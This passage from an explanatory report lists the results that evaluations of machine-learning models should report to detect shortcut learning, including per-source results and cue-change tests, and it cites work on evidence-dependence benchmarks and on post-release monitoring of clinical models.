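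- Results from several training runs, including the worst run as well as the average.
- Tests that change one cue and keep the core feature fixed, with an audit of whether the edits worked.
- Results from each new hospital, website or other source separately, with both the error rates and the gaps between groups.
- The data and labels used to choose the model. The final test should use data that had no influence on that choice.

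*Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) recommends reporting a similar combination of results for benchmarks in which a model should base its answer on supplied evidence: whether background information alone predicts the label, whether changing the evidence changes the answer, and whether the results hold with a stronger model. Any one of these could be misleading on its own.

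The report should also state which shortcuts, combinations and sources the researchers didn't test. Yang and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor clinical models after release, overall and for each patient group, because conditions can change. They noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require external validation of such models.
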